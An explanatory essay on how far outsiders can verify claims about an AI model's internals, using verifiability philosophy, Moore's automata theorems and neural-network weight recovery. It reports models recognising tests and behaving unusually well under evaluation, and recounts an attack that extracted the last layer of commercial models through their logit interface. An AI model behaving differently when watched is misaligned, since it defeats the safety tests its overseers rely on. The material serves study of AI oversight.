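# The limits of outside verification of an AI system's internal states

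## What is to be verified, by whom, and in what sense

Large language models are computer programs that produce text; ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known services built on them. The companies that develop these programs publish claims about what they can do and what goes on inside them, such as which version of a model answered a request, whether it has picked up an aim that nobody intended, and whether it can tell a test from ordinary use. Outside verification is the attempt to check such claims without relying on the developer's word alone. Anyone with the right files can check some of them. Others are hard to check even for someone who can read every number in the system, and for a few it is unclear what would count as a successful check.

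### From text to numbers and back

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers from the layer below by fixed rules, mixes in information from earlier tokens and passes the results up. The top layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. An answer of a few hundred words therefore takes several hundred passes through the stack.

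Two sets of numbers take part in this. The weights are the multipliers in the recipe. Training sets them, by nudging billions of them again and again until the model predicts text well, and afterwards they stay the same for every user. The activations are the numbers that the model computes while it processes one particular input, so they change with every word. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on which conclusions evidence from inside a model can support, define them layer by layer. If $x$ is the input, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the number of layers, then

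$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f_\theta^{(l)}\big(a^{(l-1)}\big) \ \text{ for } l = 1, \dots, L,$$

and the output is $a^{(L)}$. Anyone who has the weights and the input can thus compute every activation, apart from small rounding differences between machines. What the numbers mean is a separate question, because they come without labels.

### Four levels of claim

A model's internal state, in the broad sense, includes any fact about what is inside the model while it runs. Claims about this state fall into four levels, according to what would make them true.

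The lowest-level claims are about the numbers themselves, for example that an activation has a certain value, or that the weights on a server are the ones the developer tested in March. Comparing files or repeating a calculation settles such claims.

The procedure a model follows is a higher level of description than the numbers that implement it. A model that adds three-digit numbers correctly might have memorised many sums or might carry digits as schoolchildren do, and the answers could be identical either way. A claim about procedure is a claim about causes inside the network, and researchers usually support it by altering some part of the network and observing what changes downstream.

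Claims about representation go further and connect a pattern of numbers with something beyond the network. Examples are claims that the model represents the user as a child, holds a certain belief, or is pursuing a certain goal. A complete record of the weights and activations is not enough to verify such a claim, because verification also requires a rule for when a pattern represents something, and researchers do not agree on one. The last level is experience, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be the model.

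Developers already make or discuss claims at several of these levels in a single document. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 lists a comparison of the internals of different models, an estimate of how often Opus 4.6 registers a test without saying so, and an assessment of its welfare.

Evidence for a claim at one level is easily mistaken for evidence at the next. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusals. If the activations in some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher can write that refusal is "decodable from this layer", but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer might encode some other concept that influences both the activations and the refusal. If she changes the activations and refusals change with them, she has learned that intervening there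 has an effect under the conditions she tried, but not that she has found *the* mechanism.

The running example is a claim chosen because it involves more than one level: *when the deployed model gave this answer, it represented the conversation as a test.* "The deployed model" concerns numbers, specifically which weights were running, while "represented the conversation as a test" concerns representation. The claim is not about experience. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for cases where a model represents that it is being tested, or outputs text to that effect.

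The example matters because safety testing assumes that a model behaves under test roughly as it will in use. Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how staff at Anthropic and two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, found that the model recognised many of their tests. Anthropic reported that it "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the internal representations of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. This later statement makes the example general, and it comes from the party with the most to gain from readers' confidence in its tests.

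Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for evidence of such awareness in six open-weight models. They used sixteen pairs of short prompts, in which one prompt introduced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At each layer they recorded the activations on the last token, subtracted the evaluator version from the user version and averaged the sixteen differences. The result is a direction $\hat v$ in activation space. A new prompt $x$ gets the score $a(x)\cdot\hat v$, which measures how far its activations lie towards the "real user" end. A tool that reads a property off the activations in this way is called a probe.

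The researchers then used the probe to score prompts from real conversations and from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. At the best layer of each of the six models, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the probe puts a randomly chosen pair, one prompt from each group, in the right order; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A second language model graded 3,000 answers from each model, on a scale from 0 to 3, for signs in the text that the model thought it was being tested, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers got a zero. Across individual prompts, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and these grades stayed below 0.19 at every layer, close to what a random direction produces. But when the researchers pushed activations towards the "evaluator" end of the probe's direction while the models were writing, the average grade rose for Qwen3-8B and for two sizes of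 Olmo3, so the direction has some causal effect on the output of those three models.

This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the phrase "the model can tell" implies. A probe with an AUROC of 0.7 ranks three in ten pairs in the wrong order, and some of the models did worse than chance at several layers. Benchmark questions also differ from everyday chat in style and subject, so a direction that separates them may partly track those differences. The AUROC also describes groups of prompts, while the running example is about a single answer.

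### Who stands outside, and what they can reach

An outside observer is anyone who must judge a claim about a model without relying on its developer's word alone. These observers can have very little in common. OpenAI gave examples of their questions when it introduced a report on how developers could make their claims checkable. A user asks whether a translation service protects the privacy of sensitive documents. A regulator wants to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident. An academic wonders how to study large systems without industry's computers, and a developer wants to know whether its competitors are cutting corners.

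*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by their relationship to the audited organisation. An internal auditor belongs to the organisation. An external auditor is independent, but the organisation pays for the work and a contract sets its scope. A third-party auditor, such as a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit, has no such contract. A rival government is more distant from the organisation than any of these, since it would discount the developer's claims and probably those of any auditor chosen by the developer or its home state.

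The same claim can therefore be settled for one observer and open for another. A contracted evaluator who has read the activations does not have to take the developer's word for what they were. Someone who reads her report has to trust her and the terms she worked under.

Observers also differ in what they can access. An observer with black-box access, such as an ordinary chatbot user, can only send inputs and see outputs. One with white-box access can read and alter the model's weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes intermediate levels, including one in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results. An evaluator's access depends mostly on what the developer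 agrees to.

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Casper and colleagues hold that black-box audits miss rare failures and can mislead, partly because a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system's answers without fixing the flaw. Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is not always enough, but they treat it as the minimum and think full access is often unnecessary. They see one advantage of black-box access in that evidence from queries can be tied unambiguously to the system under audit, while other kinds of evidence are less conclusive.

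Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides having different kinds of claim in mind. Cen and Alur have a good case when the question is whether a hiring tool favours men, because that question is about the tool's outputs. They don't have a good case in the standing example, because a black-box observer of the six open models would have seen signs of evaluation awareness in almost none of the answers and could not have built the probe that gave a different reading.

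### Verified, or only more probable

No claim about the world can be verified in the everyday sense of being established once and for all. Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who tied the meaning of a statement to the way one would check it. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), he gave the example of the sentence that there is a white sheet of paper on the table. One can look at the paper, handle it and run a chemical test, but the sentence implies endlessly many further observations, more than anyone could make. Observations can only confirm it more and more. People eventually stop checking and accept the sentence, and Carnap held that no general rule fixes when they do. Acceptance is a practical decision that the observations constrain but do not fully determine.

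Cen and Alur put the same decision in statistical terms by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for instance that the system complies with the law, and abandons it only when the evidence against it passes a threshold. The threshold determines how often she will wrongly abandon the presumption and how often she will wrongly keep it. A probe that misorders up to three pairs in ten is middling evidence, so her conclusion would depend mostly on the presumption she started from. Such a probe would probably not overturn the presumption that a model took a given conversation for ordinary use, or the opposite presumption.

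To verify a claim, an outsider needs evidence that is strong enough, and independent enough of the party making the claim, that the outsider need not trust that party. Much evidence makes a claim more probable but falls far short of this standard.

Anthropic trained a system to translate activations into English sentences. In the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the commentator Dubach reports Anthropic's finding that the translations contained a thought like "this is an evaluation" on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and on under 1% of real conversations. These figures should probably make a reader think evaluation awareness is more likely, but she has only the company's word for them and cannot inspect the model's activations herself.

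Even with complete access to its model, Anthropic can confirm only indirectly what an activation encodes. In *Natural language autoencoders*, which introduces the method of translating activations into English, its researchers admit that "we can't directly check whether an explanation is accurate", because nobody knows independently what an activation encodes. They instead train a second copy of the model to rebuild the original activation from the English text, and count a good reconstruction as evidence for the translation.

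Heidari and colleagues' result is less striking but easier to verify. The weights and code are public, so a sceptic with enough hardware can repeat the measurement without trusting anyone. Repeating the measurement could confirm it, but would not show whether the direction amounts to a representation of being tested.

### The far side of the Moon

It matters a great deal why an outsider cannot verify a claim. Philosophers studying meaning in the 1930s worked out part of the answer.

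In *Language, Truth, and Logic*, Ayer (1952) distinguishes practical verifiability from verifiability in principle. (The 1952 edition is a reprint; the book first appeared in 1936, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*.) His example is the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the Moon. No rocket could take him there to look, but he knew which observations would settle the question, so he counted the claim as verifiable in principle though not in practice. He contrasted it with F. H. Bradley's metaphysical claim that the Absolute enters into evolution and progress but is itself incapable of them. Ayer could conceive of no observation that would bear on this claim, and he concluded that it states nothing.

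Schlick, another member of the Vienna Circle, uses the same example in *Meaning and verification* (1936) but draws his line in a different place. He calls a check empirically possible if it is compatible with the laws of nature. This category is wider than Ayer's practical one, since a trip around the Moon broke no law of nature in 1936, though nobody had the means to make it. He calls a check logically possible if one can describe it without breaking the rules of one's own language, and he holds that only this kind matters for meaning. Statements about the far side of the Moon would still make sense, he writes, even if natural law forbade every journey there. He calls questions that circumstances prevent us from answering "technically unanswerable", and later generations may answer them. But he argues that a question no conceivable check could answer is not a question at all, so "no meaningful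 problem can be insoluble in principle".

On 7 October 1959, sooner than either man might have guessed, the Soviet spacecraft Luna 3 passed the Moon and photographed its far side. According to NASA's *First Close-up of the Moon from Luna 3*, it took 29 very noisy, low-resolution photographs in forty minutes, covering 70% of the far side.

To anyone outside the Soviet Union, the Soviet photographs of the Moon's far side were a rival state's claim about a place nobody else could see. Whitaker (1962), at the University of Arizona, tested part of that claim in *Evaluation of the Russian Photographs of the Moon's Far Side*. A strip sixty degrees wide appeared both in the Soviet pictures and in photographs from Earth. He used a special projector to show the strip as it would have looked from the spacecraft, and judged the quality of the Soviet pictures by comparing them with this view. The photographs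 were usable, but the map that Soviet astronomers in Moscow had drawn from them contained many misidentifications.

One of the features named from the pictures was a mountain range, the Soviet Mountains. ELTE's *Sternberg Institute's Chart of the Reverse Side of the Moon (1960)*, an entry in a Hungarian university's catalogue of planetary maps, records that the "mountains" were bright rays from a crater lying across the rim of a basin. Ayer's proposition did not depend on this one range, but astronomers had misread the photographs, and it took later surveys to correct the mistake.

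A practical limit is an obstacle that more access, money, time or better tools would remove, like the one that once kept people from seeing the far side of the Moon. A user who cannot see a commercial model's activations faces a practical limit, since the developer could show them to her. An in-principle limit would remain even for an observer with full access and unlimited computation. It could arise if incompatible explanations of a network fitted every possible observation equally well, or if no observation bore on whether a model has experiences. Schlick and Ayer would have said that a claim facing such a limit has no factual content. Few philosophers now share that conclusion, but one can accept the distinction between the two kinds of limit without it.

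### Why a third class is needed

Schlick argued that "rivers flow uphill" is verifiable because it is logically possible for rivers to flow uphill. Carnap agreed that the sentence is verifiable, but he argued that this is because the *process of checking* is physically possible, since a surveyor can go out with instruments and measure. Whether a claim is checkable then depends on what somebody would have to do to check it, and neither man took into account how long that would take.

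Suppose a developer claims that no prompt of exactly 100 tokens will make its model reveal a password that it has instructions to keep secret. Running the model on every such prompt and reading the answers would settle the claim. An observer with the weights could run any one prompt in seconds. But if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, which is a typical size, there are $(10^5)^{100} = 10^{500}$ prompts to try. A billion computers, each testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, would have tested fewer than $10^{36}$ by now. Casper and colleagues likewise call a complete understanding "intractable" in black-box audits because there are so many possible inputs.

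Ayer's distinction would group the password claim with the claim about mountains on the Moon, because we know what would decide it. That grouping is correct but unhelpful, since no funding or engineering will ever supply $10^{500}$ runs. The claim also differs from the general laws that Ayer discusses, such as "arsenic is poisonous", which no finite series of observations could settle because they cover infinitely many cases. The list of prompts is finite, so an observer with unlimited computation could check every one. The obstacle is a separate kind of limit, the computational limit, which remains even with full access because the check needs more computation than anyone could perform.

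The numerical part of the standing example avoids this difficulty. It concerns one answer in one conversation, and an observer who has the weights and the text can easily recompute the activations. A regulator would prefer a broader assurance that the model *never* behaves differently when it takes a conversation for a test. That is harder to verify because it covers every conversation the model could have. There are too many to test one by one, but this doesn't rule out other methods. Mathematicians routinely prove statements about infinitely many numbers without testing each, and someone with the weights might find a comparable shortcut for a network. To show that a claim faces a computational limit, one has to argue that no such shortcut exists.

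## What inputs and outputs reveal about a hidden mechanism

A person with an ordinary chatbot account can send messages and read replies, and has to infer everything else. "Gedanken-experiments [thought experiments] on Sequential Machines" (1956), by the Bell Telephone Laboratories mathematician Edward Moore, examines what an experimenter can work out about the inside of a machine by giving it inputs and recording its outputs. Moore did not allow the experimenter to open the machine, a restriction he admitted was somewhat artificial. He likened the experimenter to a psychiatrist, who learns about a patient's brain by talking and listening, as opposed to a brain surgeon. A chatbot user is also limited to conversation, while a researcher with the model's weights can examine the system's insides directly, as a surgeon can.

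### Four states and a question about the past

Each of Moore's machines is always in one of a finite number of states. The current state determines the output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state. The experimenter sees the outputs but never the states. One of Moore's examples, machine A, has four states, two possible inputs and two possible outputs.

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
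| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q1 | 0 | q4 | q3 |
| q2 | 0 | q1 | q3 |
| q3 | 0 | q4 | q4 |
| q4 | 1 | q2 | q2 |

Suppose an experimenter has this table and wants to know which state the machine was in when she received it. If the first output is 1, the machine was in q4. If the first output is 0, it could have been in q1, q2 or q3.

Suppose the machine starts in q1. If she enters 0, it moves to q4 and outputs 1. This rules out q2, because a machine in q2 would have moved to q1 and output 0. It doesn't rule out q3, which also leads to q4. Later inputs can't rule out q3 either, because machines that began in q1 and q3 are now in the same state and will produce identical outputs. If she enters 1 instead, the machine moves to q3 and outputs 0. This rules out q3, which would have led to q4, but she can no longer distinguish q1 from q2, because both lead to q3. Whichever input she enters first, she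 can't confirm that the machine began in q1.

With two copies of the machine, both in the same starting state, an experimenter can tell whether that state was q1, q2 or q3. She enters 0 into one copy and 1 into the other. If they started in q1, the outputs are 1 and 0. If they started in q2, both are 0, and if they started in q3, both are 1.

*Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) recounts that later writers suggested the single-copy result as a discrete model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics. The comparison is apt in one respect, since making the first measurement spoils the second.

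An experimenter with a single copy of the machine can determine its present state, though she may never be able to recover its starting state. Once she has seen machine A's first output and the output after entering 1, she always knows its current state: outputs of 0 then 0 mean q3, 0 then 1 mean q4, and 1 then 0 mean q2. Moore proved more generally that if a machine has $n$ states and no two of them behave alike, an experiment of at most $n(n-1)/2$ inputs is enough to determine its state at the end.

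The claim that a model represented a conversation as a test *when it gave this answer* is also about a past state. If a user later asks the chatbot whether it took her question for a test, she is giving a new input to a machine whose state has since changed. The reply is another output that she has to interpret like the others.

### A rival that passes every test

The experimenter had the table for machine A, but Moore's second theorem concerns someone who has to work out the table from experiments. It states that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, even one with many copies, there are other machines that would have given the same results, although some further experiment would distinguish them from the original machine.

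Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has $N$ inputs, a machine can match the original for the first $N$ inputs and differ after that.

Such a rival is easy to build. Suppose the longest run in an experiment on machine A has 1,000 inputs. We can link 1,001 copies of A's table in sequence, so that every input also moves the machine to the next copy. In the last copy, we redirect an arrow so that the next output is wrong. Since A has four states, the new machine has $4 \times 1{,}001 = 4{,}004$. It matches A for 1,000 inputs and can give a wrong output on the next one.

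*Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) proves that if the original machine has $s$ states, and $\sigma$ is the shortest test that isn't the start of a longer test in the set, then some faulty machine with $(|\sigma|+1)\,s$ states passes every test. The paper's example is a two-state machine with two tests, 0000 and 100. Here $\sigma$ is 100, so the formula gives $(3+1) \times 2 = 8$ states. The faulty machine can never reach four of these, so a version with only the other four also passes both tests.

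Moore concluded that "it will never be possible to perform experiments on a completely unknown machine" that identify it among all machines of this kind. Fields (2012) quotes this remark in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* and explains that finite observation can put a lower bound on the number of states a machine has, because a record may be too complicated for a small machine to have produced, but can never put an upper bound on it. Fields adds that scientists can still build a model of a system and rely on it, but they cannot assume the model is complete.

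How much the theorem matters to a tester depends on how the rival machine might arise. A random manufacturing fault is unlikely to produce a machine that counts to 1,000 and then misbehaves, so a thousand correct outputs are good evidence about the next one. They are weaker evidence if the builder wanted to pass the test, or if training rewarded the machine for passing it, as may happen with models that behave differently when tested.

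A longer experiment would expose any one of these rivals, but other pairs of machines always behave identically. Calude and colleagues give the example of a one-state machine that always outputs 0 and a two-state machine whose states both output 0 and lead only back to themselves. They also construct two ten-state machines with the same behaviour, neither of which copies the other's wiring even loosely. They prove that the smallest machine with a given behaviour is unique apart from the names of its states. Even an endless experiment could therefore identify only this smallest machine. The real one might contain any amount of extra machinery that never affects an output.

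These results describe practical limits rather than in-principle ones because, as with the far side of the Moon, more access removes them. An engineer who opens the box and traces the wiring can read the table directly.

### What a limit on size buys

In later theorems, Moore showed that an experimenter can identify a machine if she knows a limit on its number of states. For an experimenter with only one copy of the machine, he also assumed that every state can be reached from every other and that no two states behave alike.

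A limit on the number of states leaves only finitely many candidates. With four states, two inputs and two outputs, there are $4^8 \times 2^4 = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible tables. Suppose two of these machines, with eight states between them, behave differently. Sorting the states by output gives at least two groups, and each extra input that reveals anything new must split at least one group. Eight states can form at most eight groups, so there are at most six further splits, and any difference must show within six inputs. An experimenter with 64 copies can try all $2^6 = 64$ input sequences of that length and determine the machine's behaviour completely. In general, this method needs $d^{2n-2}$ copies for $n$ states and $d$ inputs, which is 262,144 copies for ten states and two inputs.

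A cleverer method can't avoid this growth in the worst case. *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, a set of lecture slides by the computer scientist Mihalis Yannakakis, illustrates why with the combination lock, an example that goes back to Moore. The right input moves the lock one state closer to opening, a wrong input spoils the attempt, and the outputs don't show any progress until the lock opens. Even someone who knows everything about an $n$-state lock except its combination must try all $d^{\,n-1}$ combinations. A language model that reveals its password only after one particular 100-token prompt is such a lock, with $10^{500}$ combinations.

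*Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) describes how the computer scientist Dana Angluin got around this problem. She first proved that an algorithm that knows the number of states can always finish, though in the worst case it needs exponentially many queries. Her later algorithm, L\*, adds a teacher. L\* tests the machine and proposes a complete table, and the teacher either confirms the table or supplies an input sequence on which it fails. With a teacher and a way to reset the machine, the work grows only polynomially.

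For a commercial model, only the developer could act as the teacher. The learner can check a "no" by running the counterexample that comes with it, but she has to trust a "yes", which is the answer she needs in order to stop. In practice, people who use L\* often replace the teacher with more testing, which brings back the original difficulty.

#### Checking a machine against its blueprint

The problem is far easier if the observer has a complete specification and only wants to know whether the box conforms to it. The standard solution, the W-method from the 1970s, derives a finite list of tests from the specification. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that if a box passes all of them and has no more states than the specification, it will give the right outputs on all of the infinitely many input sequences. The list is also reasonably short. According to Yannakakis,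 if the machine has a reliable reset, the total length of the tests grows in proportion to $dn^3$, and no method does better in general. Without a reset, a randomised method needs a length of about $dn^4\log n$.

The guarantee holds only if the box has no more states than the specification. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives a bound on the number of tests that grows as $n^2 d^{\,e+1}$ if the box might have $e$ extra states. For machine A, ignoring constant factors, this means about 32 tests with no extra states and about 33,000 with ten.

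Ten extra states is a very small allowance. Vaandrager and Melse note that each additional yes-or-no variable inside a machine can double its number of states, and that a tester of a black box usually has no sensible way to set a small limit on extra states. Five such variables could turn four states into 128, and the formula then gives about $2^{129}$ tests, or $7 \times 10^{38}$.

Vaandrager and Melse propose replacing the limit on the number of states with a more realistic assumption. The tester lists input sequences that reach every state in the specification, and assumes that any additional state in the box can be reached by one of these sequences followed by at most $k$ more inputs. The number of states allowed grows exponentially with $k$, and they prove that two established families of test suites already catch every fault in this larger class. The assumption is plausible for ordinary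 programming errors, since a bug is usually close to something the program was meant to do. It would fail for a deliberately planted trigger that takes more than $k$ inputs to reach, and the tester could not tell from the outputs that it had failed.

### A chatbot as one of Moore's machines

A chat service is also a finite machine, because its numbers have limited precision and the model can take in only a limited amount of text. Its state is everything that can affect the next output. For a bare model with fixed weights, the state is just the conversation so far, but even that allows as many states as the password lock has combinations, so the limit on the number of states is too large to be useful.

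Commercial services usually have additional state the user can't see. The developer may place instructions ahead of her first message. The model may write long reasoning that the service hides or shows only in summary, and a router may send her message to one of several models depending on the message's difficulty or the server load. In Moore's terms, she may know neither the starting state nor the table.

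She does have an advantage over the experimenter with one copy of machine A, because she can open new sessions. If each session starts from the same state, she has as many copies as she can pay for. Suppose she suspects that a shopping assistant has secret instructions to favour one brand. If she asks about this directly, her question may affect everything the assistant says afterwards in that conversation. In a second session she can ask for a recommendation without raising the subject, and in a third she can pose as someone who dislikes the brand. She can then compare three replies from the same starting state, which a single conversation could not give her.

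Sampling complicates the comparison, because a language model can give different replies to the same text. Yannakakis treats testing as a game between the tester and the system. If the system's choices are random and the tester can reliably reset it, she can repeat the tests until the chance of missing a fault is as small as she likes. If the choices work against her, she needs a strategy that succeeds whatever the system does, even though she can only partly observe its state. Finding such a strategy may take exponential time.

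Two new sessions with an AI system may reach different models, or the developer may have changed the hidden instructions between them. Fields restates Moore's theorem to say that no finite record of observations can prove that the same system produced them all. In his example, an observer's Geiger counter reads three counts per second one metre from a cobalt-60 sample. It would typically give the same reading two metres from a caesium-137 sample with four times the activity, so someone could swap the sources without her noticing if she had only the counter. Similarly, a user who pools a hundred answers to describe "the model" is assuming that one model produced them all.

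Testing from outside is still useful for measuring behavior. A tester can use a few thousand sessions to estimate how often a service gives wrong drug doses, and may not need to know what mechanism produces the answers. But a claim about evaluation awareness depends on the mechanism, because two services could give the same replies in every session while only one of them represents some of its users as testers.

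### From outputs back to weights

Moore's theorems apply to a box that could contain any finite machine. An observer who knows that the box contains a neural network of a certain design can infer much more about the mechanism from its inputs and outputs, although some ambiguity remains.

An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. Consider two networks with a single neuron each:

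$$f(x) = 3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2x), \qquad g(x) = 1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(6x).$$

The networks $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(6x)$ give the same output for every input, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cx) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for every positive $c$. For $x = 5$, the first gives $3 \times 10 = 30$ and the second gives $1 \times 30 = 30$. For $x = -5$, both give 0. Any two positive weights whose product is 6 would produce the same outputs, so an observer cannot determine from queries whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 6 and 1.

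In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) list this scaling as one of two symmetries that every ReLU network has. The other is that the neurons in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the output. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders. Neither symmetry seems to matter much for understanding a network, because they change only the units and labels of the same calculation. The more interesting question is whether outputs determine everything else about the network.

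The mathematician Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that networks built on the tanh function have only symmetries analogous to scaling and reordering, as Rolnick and Körding note. The symmetries of a ReLU network depend on its weights. Every architecture includes networks whose only symmetries are scaling and reordering, but there are also networks with more, and these aren't just rare exceptions. For example, if two connected neurons are never active for the same input, a small change to the weight between them doesn't affect any output.

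#### Finding the kinks

Rolnick and Körding also devised a method for recovering the weights, which is easiest to see with one input. The function $3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-4)$ is zero up to $x = 2$ and then rises with a slope of 6. An observer can find the kink by comparing slopes over shorter and shorter intervals. From its position she can calculate the ratio of the bias to the incoming weight, and from the slope, the product of the two weights. This lets her recover the weights and bias, but only up to scaling.

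With many inputs, the kinks caused by one neuron form a surface. This surface is flat for a neuron in the first layer, but for a neuron in a later layer it bends wherever it crosses the surface of a neuron from an earlier layer. The algorithm draws random lines through the space of inputs, finds the kinks along them and fits a flat surface to each. It then tests which surfaces stay flat far from the kink. Those belong to the first layer, and their equations give that layer's weights. How much the other surfaces bend gives the weights of the next layer, and so on for each later layer.

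Rolnick and Körding prove that their algorithm recovers the network up to scaling and reordering if certain conditions hold, mainly that the surfaces of any two connected neurons cross somewhere. They tested it on small networks, some untrained and some trained to recognise handwritten digits or memorise random data. It very accurately recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, though it sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights.

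This is consistent with Moore's result, because the observer already knows that the box contains a fully connected ReLU network, and that knowledge serves the same purpose as his limit on the number of states. She also needs exact outputs, and the researchers concede that a designer could defeat the method by adding noise. They also mention that random lines may rarely hit a surface that closes on itself. A neuron that affects the output only in a tiny region of the input space would be analogous to the combination lock.

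### One layer of a commercial model

Language models are much harder to recover in this way. They take tokens as input, so an observer can't move the input along a line in small steps. They are also far larger than the networks in these experiments, and they contain components other than ReLU layers.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, nevertheless recovered some exact facts about commercial models from their outputs, by starting at the other end. The last step in a language model turns a list of $h$ activations, $g(p)$ for a prompt $p$, into a score for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

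$$z = W g(p).$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights with $l$ rows and $h$ columns, and $h$, the width of the model, is much smaller than $l$. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same $h$ columns. If $h$ were 2 and $l$ were 3, all the lists would lie on a plane in three-dimensional space, so a third list would add no new direction to the first two. An observer can find $h$ by collecting lists for many random prompts and counting the independent directions. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048, the model's width, and stayed there.

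The researchers knew of no commercial service that gave out the full list of scores. But some services reported log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers gave a large bonus to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside a fixed reference token, and then subtracted the bonus. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them the whole list, apart from a constant that makes no difference.

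"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports tests of its method, done with OpenAI's permission, on five of the company's models that were available on 1 January 2024. The model ada had a width of 1,024 and babbage 2,048. Recovering the whole last layer cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. The researchers also measured the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800, but agreed not to publish those widths or extract the models' last layers.

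The recovered layer had the same kind of ambiguity as the single neuron. The method yields $W$ multiplied by an unknown $h \times h$ table of numbers, because the layers below could apply the inverse of any such table that the architecture permits and produce the same scores. The researchers prove that, for models of this type, no method based on the scores alone could recover $W$ exactly.

The researchers checked their answers in two ways. OpenAI confirmed the widths, a reversal of the usual roles in which the developer checked an outsider's claim about its own model. The researchers also tried the method on six open models with known widths, and in five cases it was off by at most one. For the smallest version of GPT-2 it gave 757 instead of 768, which they traced to the model effectively using only 757 of its dimensions. The method recovered the width in use, much as an endless experiment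 on one of Moore's machines would reveal only the smallest equivalent machine.

A provider could also falsify the result. Carlini and colleagues describe one possible defence, which is to add dimensions of random noise that are too weak to affect the answers noticeably but strong enough to be counted. They made the 768-dimensional GPT-2 appear to have 1,024 dimensions. An outside observer therefore could not rely on this measurement to verify a developer's statement about the size of its model if the developer had a motive to mislead her.

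The researchers reported the weakness before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Even with the old interfaces, the researchers saw no obvious way to get past the last layer, because the rest of the network isn't linear. So outputs did reveal exact internal numbers, but only while the providers offered an unusually informative interface, and knowing a model's width is far from knowing what it represents.

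### Block's table

Even an observer who could see every possible output of a model would not know how the model produces them. The philosopher Ned Block made the classic argument for this in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply the ability to respond sensibly, for example in a Turing test, where a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine.

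Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that would fit into a test of fixed length and store them all in a machine. When the judge types her first message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When she types again, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. Its replies would be as sensible as those the programmers wrote. Block concluded that the machine still has the intelligence of a toaster, because it only searches a list.

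The same construction works for evaluation awareness. A table could list a model's reply to every conversation up to some length, with the random draws fixed in advance. It would give the same outputs as the model, including in conversations that the model represents as tests. But the table only retrieves an entry to produce each reply. If retrieving an entry is not enough to represent a conversation as a test, then no number of outputs can entail that the model did so.

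Nobody could build such a table. If there were only ten sensible choices for each token, a conversation of 100 tokens would need $10^{100}$ entries, and the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block replied that this didn't matter, because his argument was about the concept of intelligence and needed only a machine that is logically possible. That reply is fair for his purpose, but an observer who wants to verify a claim about an actual machine can use its size as evidence about its mechanism.

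The addition model discussed earlier might have memorised its sums. There are a million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, and a table of their sums would fit into a few megabytes, so a model could score perfectly on three-digit sums by memorisation alone. Numbers with 20 digits form about $10^{40}$ pairs, far more than any computer can store. If the model gets a large random sample of these sums right, it must be using some procedure that works for sums it has never seen. Its mistakes may be a clue to which procedure, for instance if they cluster in sums with long chains of carries, although a different procedure could fail in the same places.

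Here the observer has learned something about the mechanism almost entirely from its outputs. But she also needed to know roughly how much the machine could store, which is a fact about its inside. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, she would normally have to get that fact from the developer.

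## What behavioural tests show when a system may recognise them

A developer who reports that a model refused 10,000 dangerous requests usually wants readers to infer that the model will keep refusing when millions of people use it, because refusing is a lasting part of how it works. This inference is justified only if the tests resemble real use and the model does not behave differently because it is being tested.

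### What 10,000 clean trials establish

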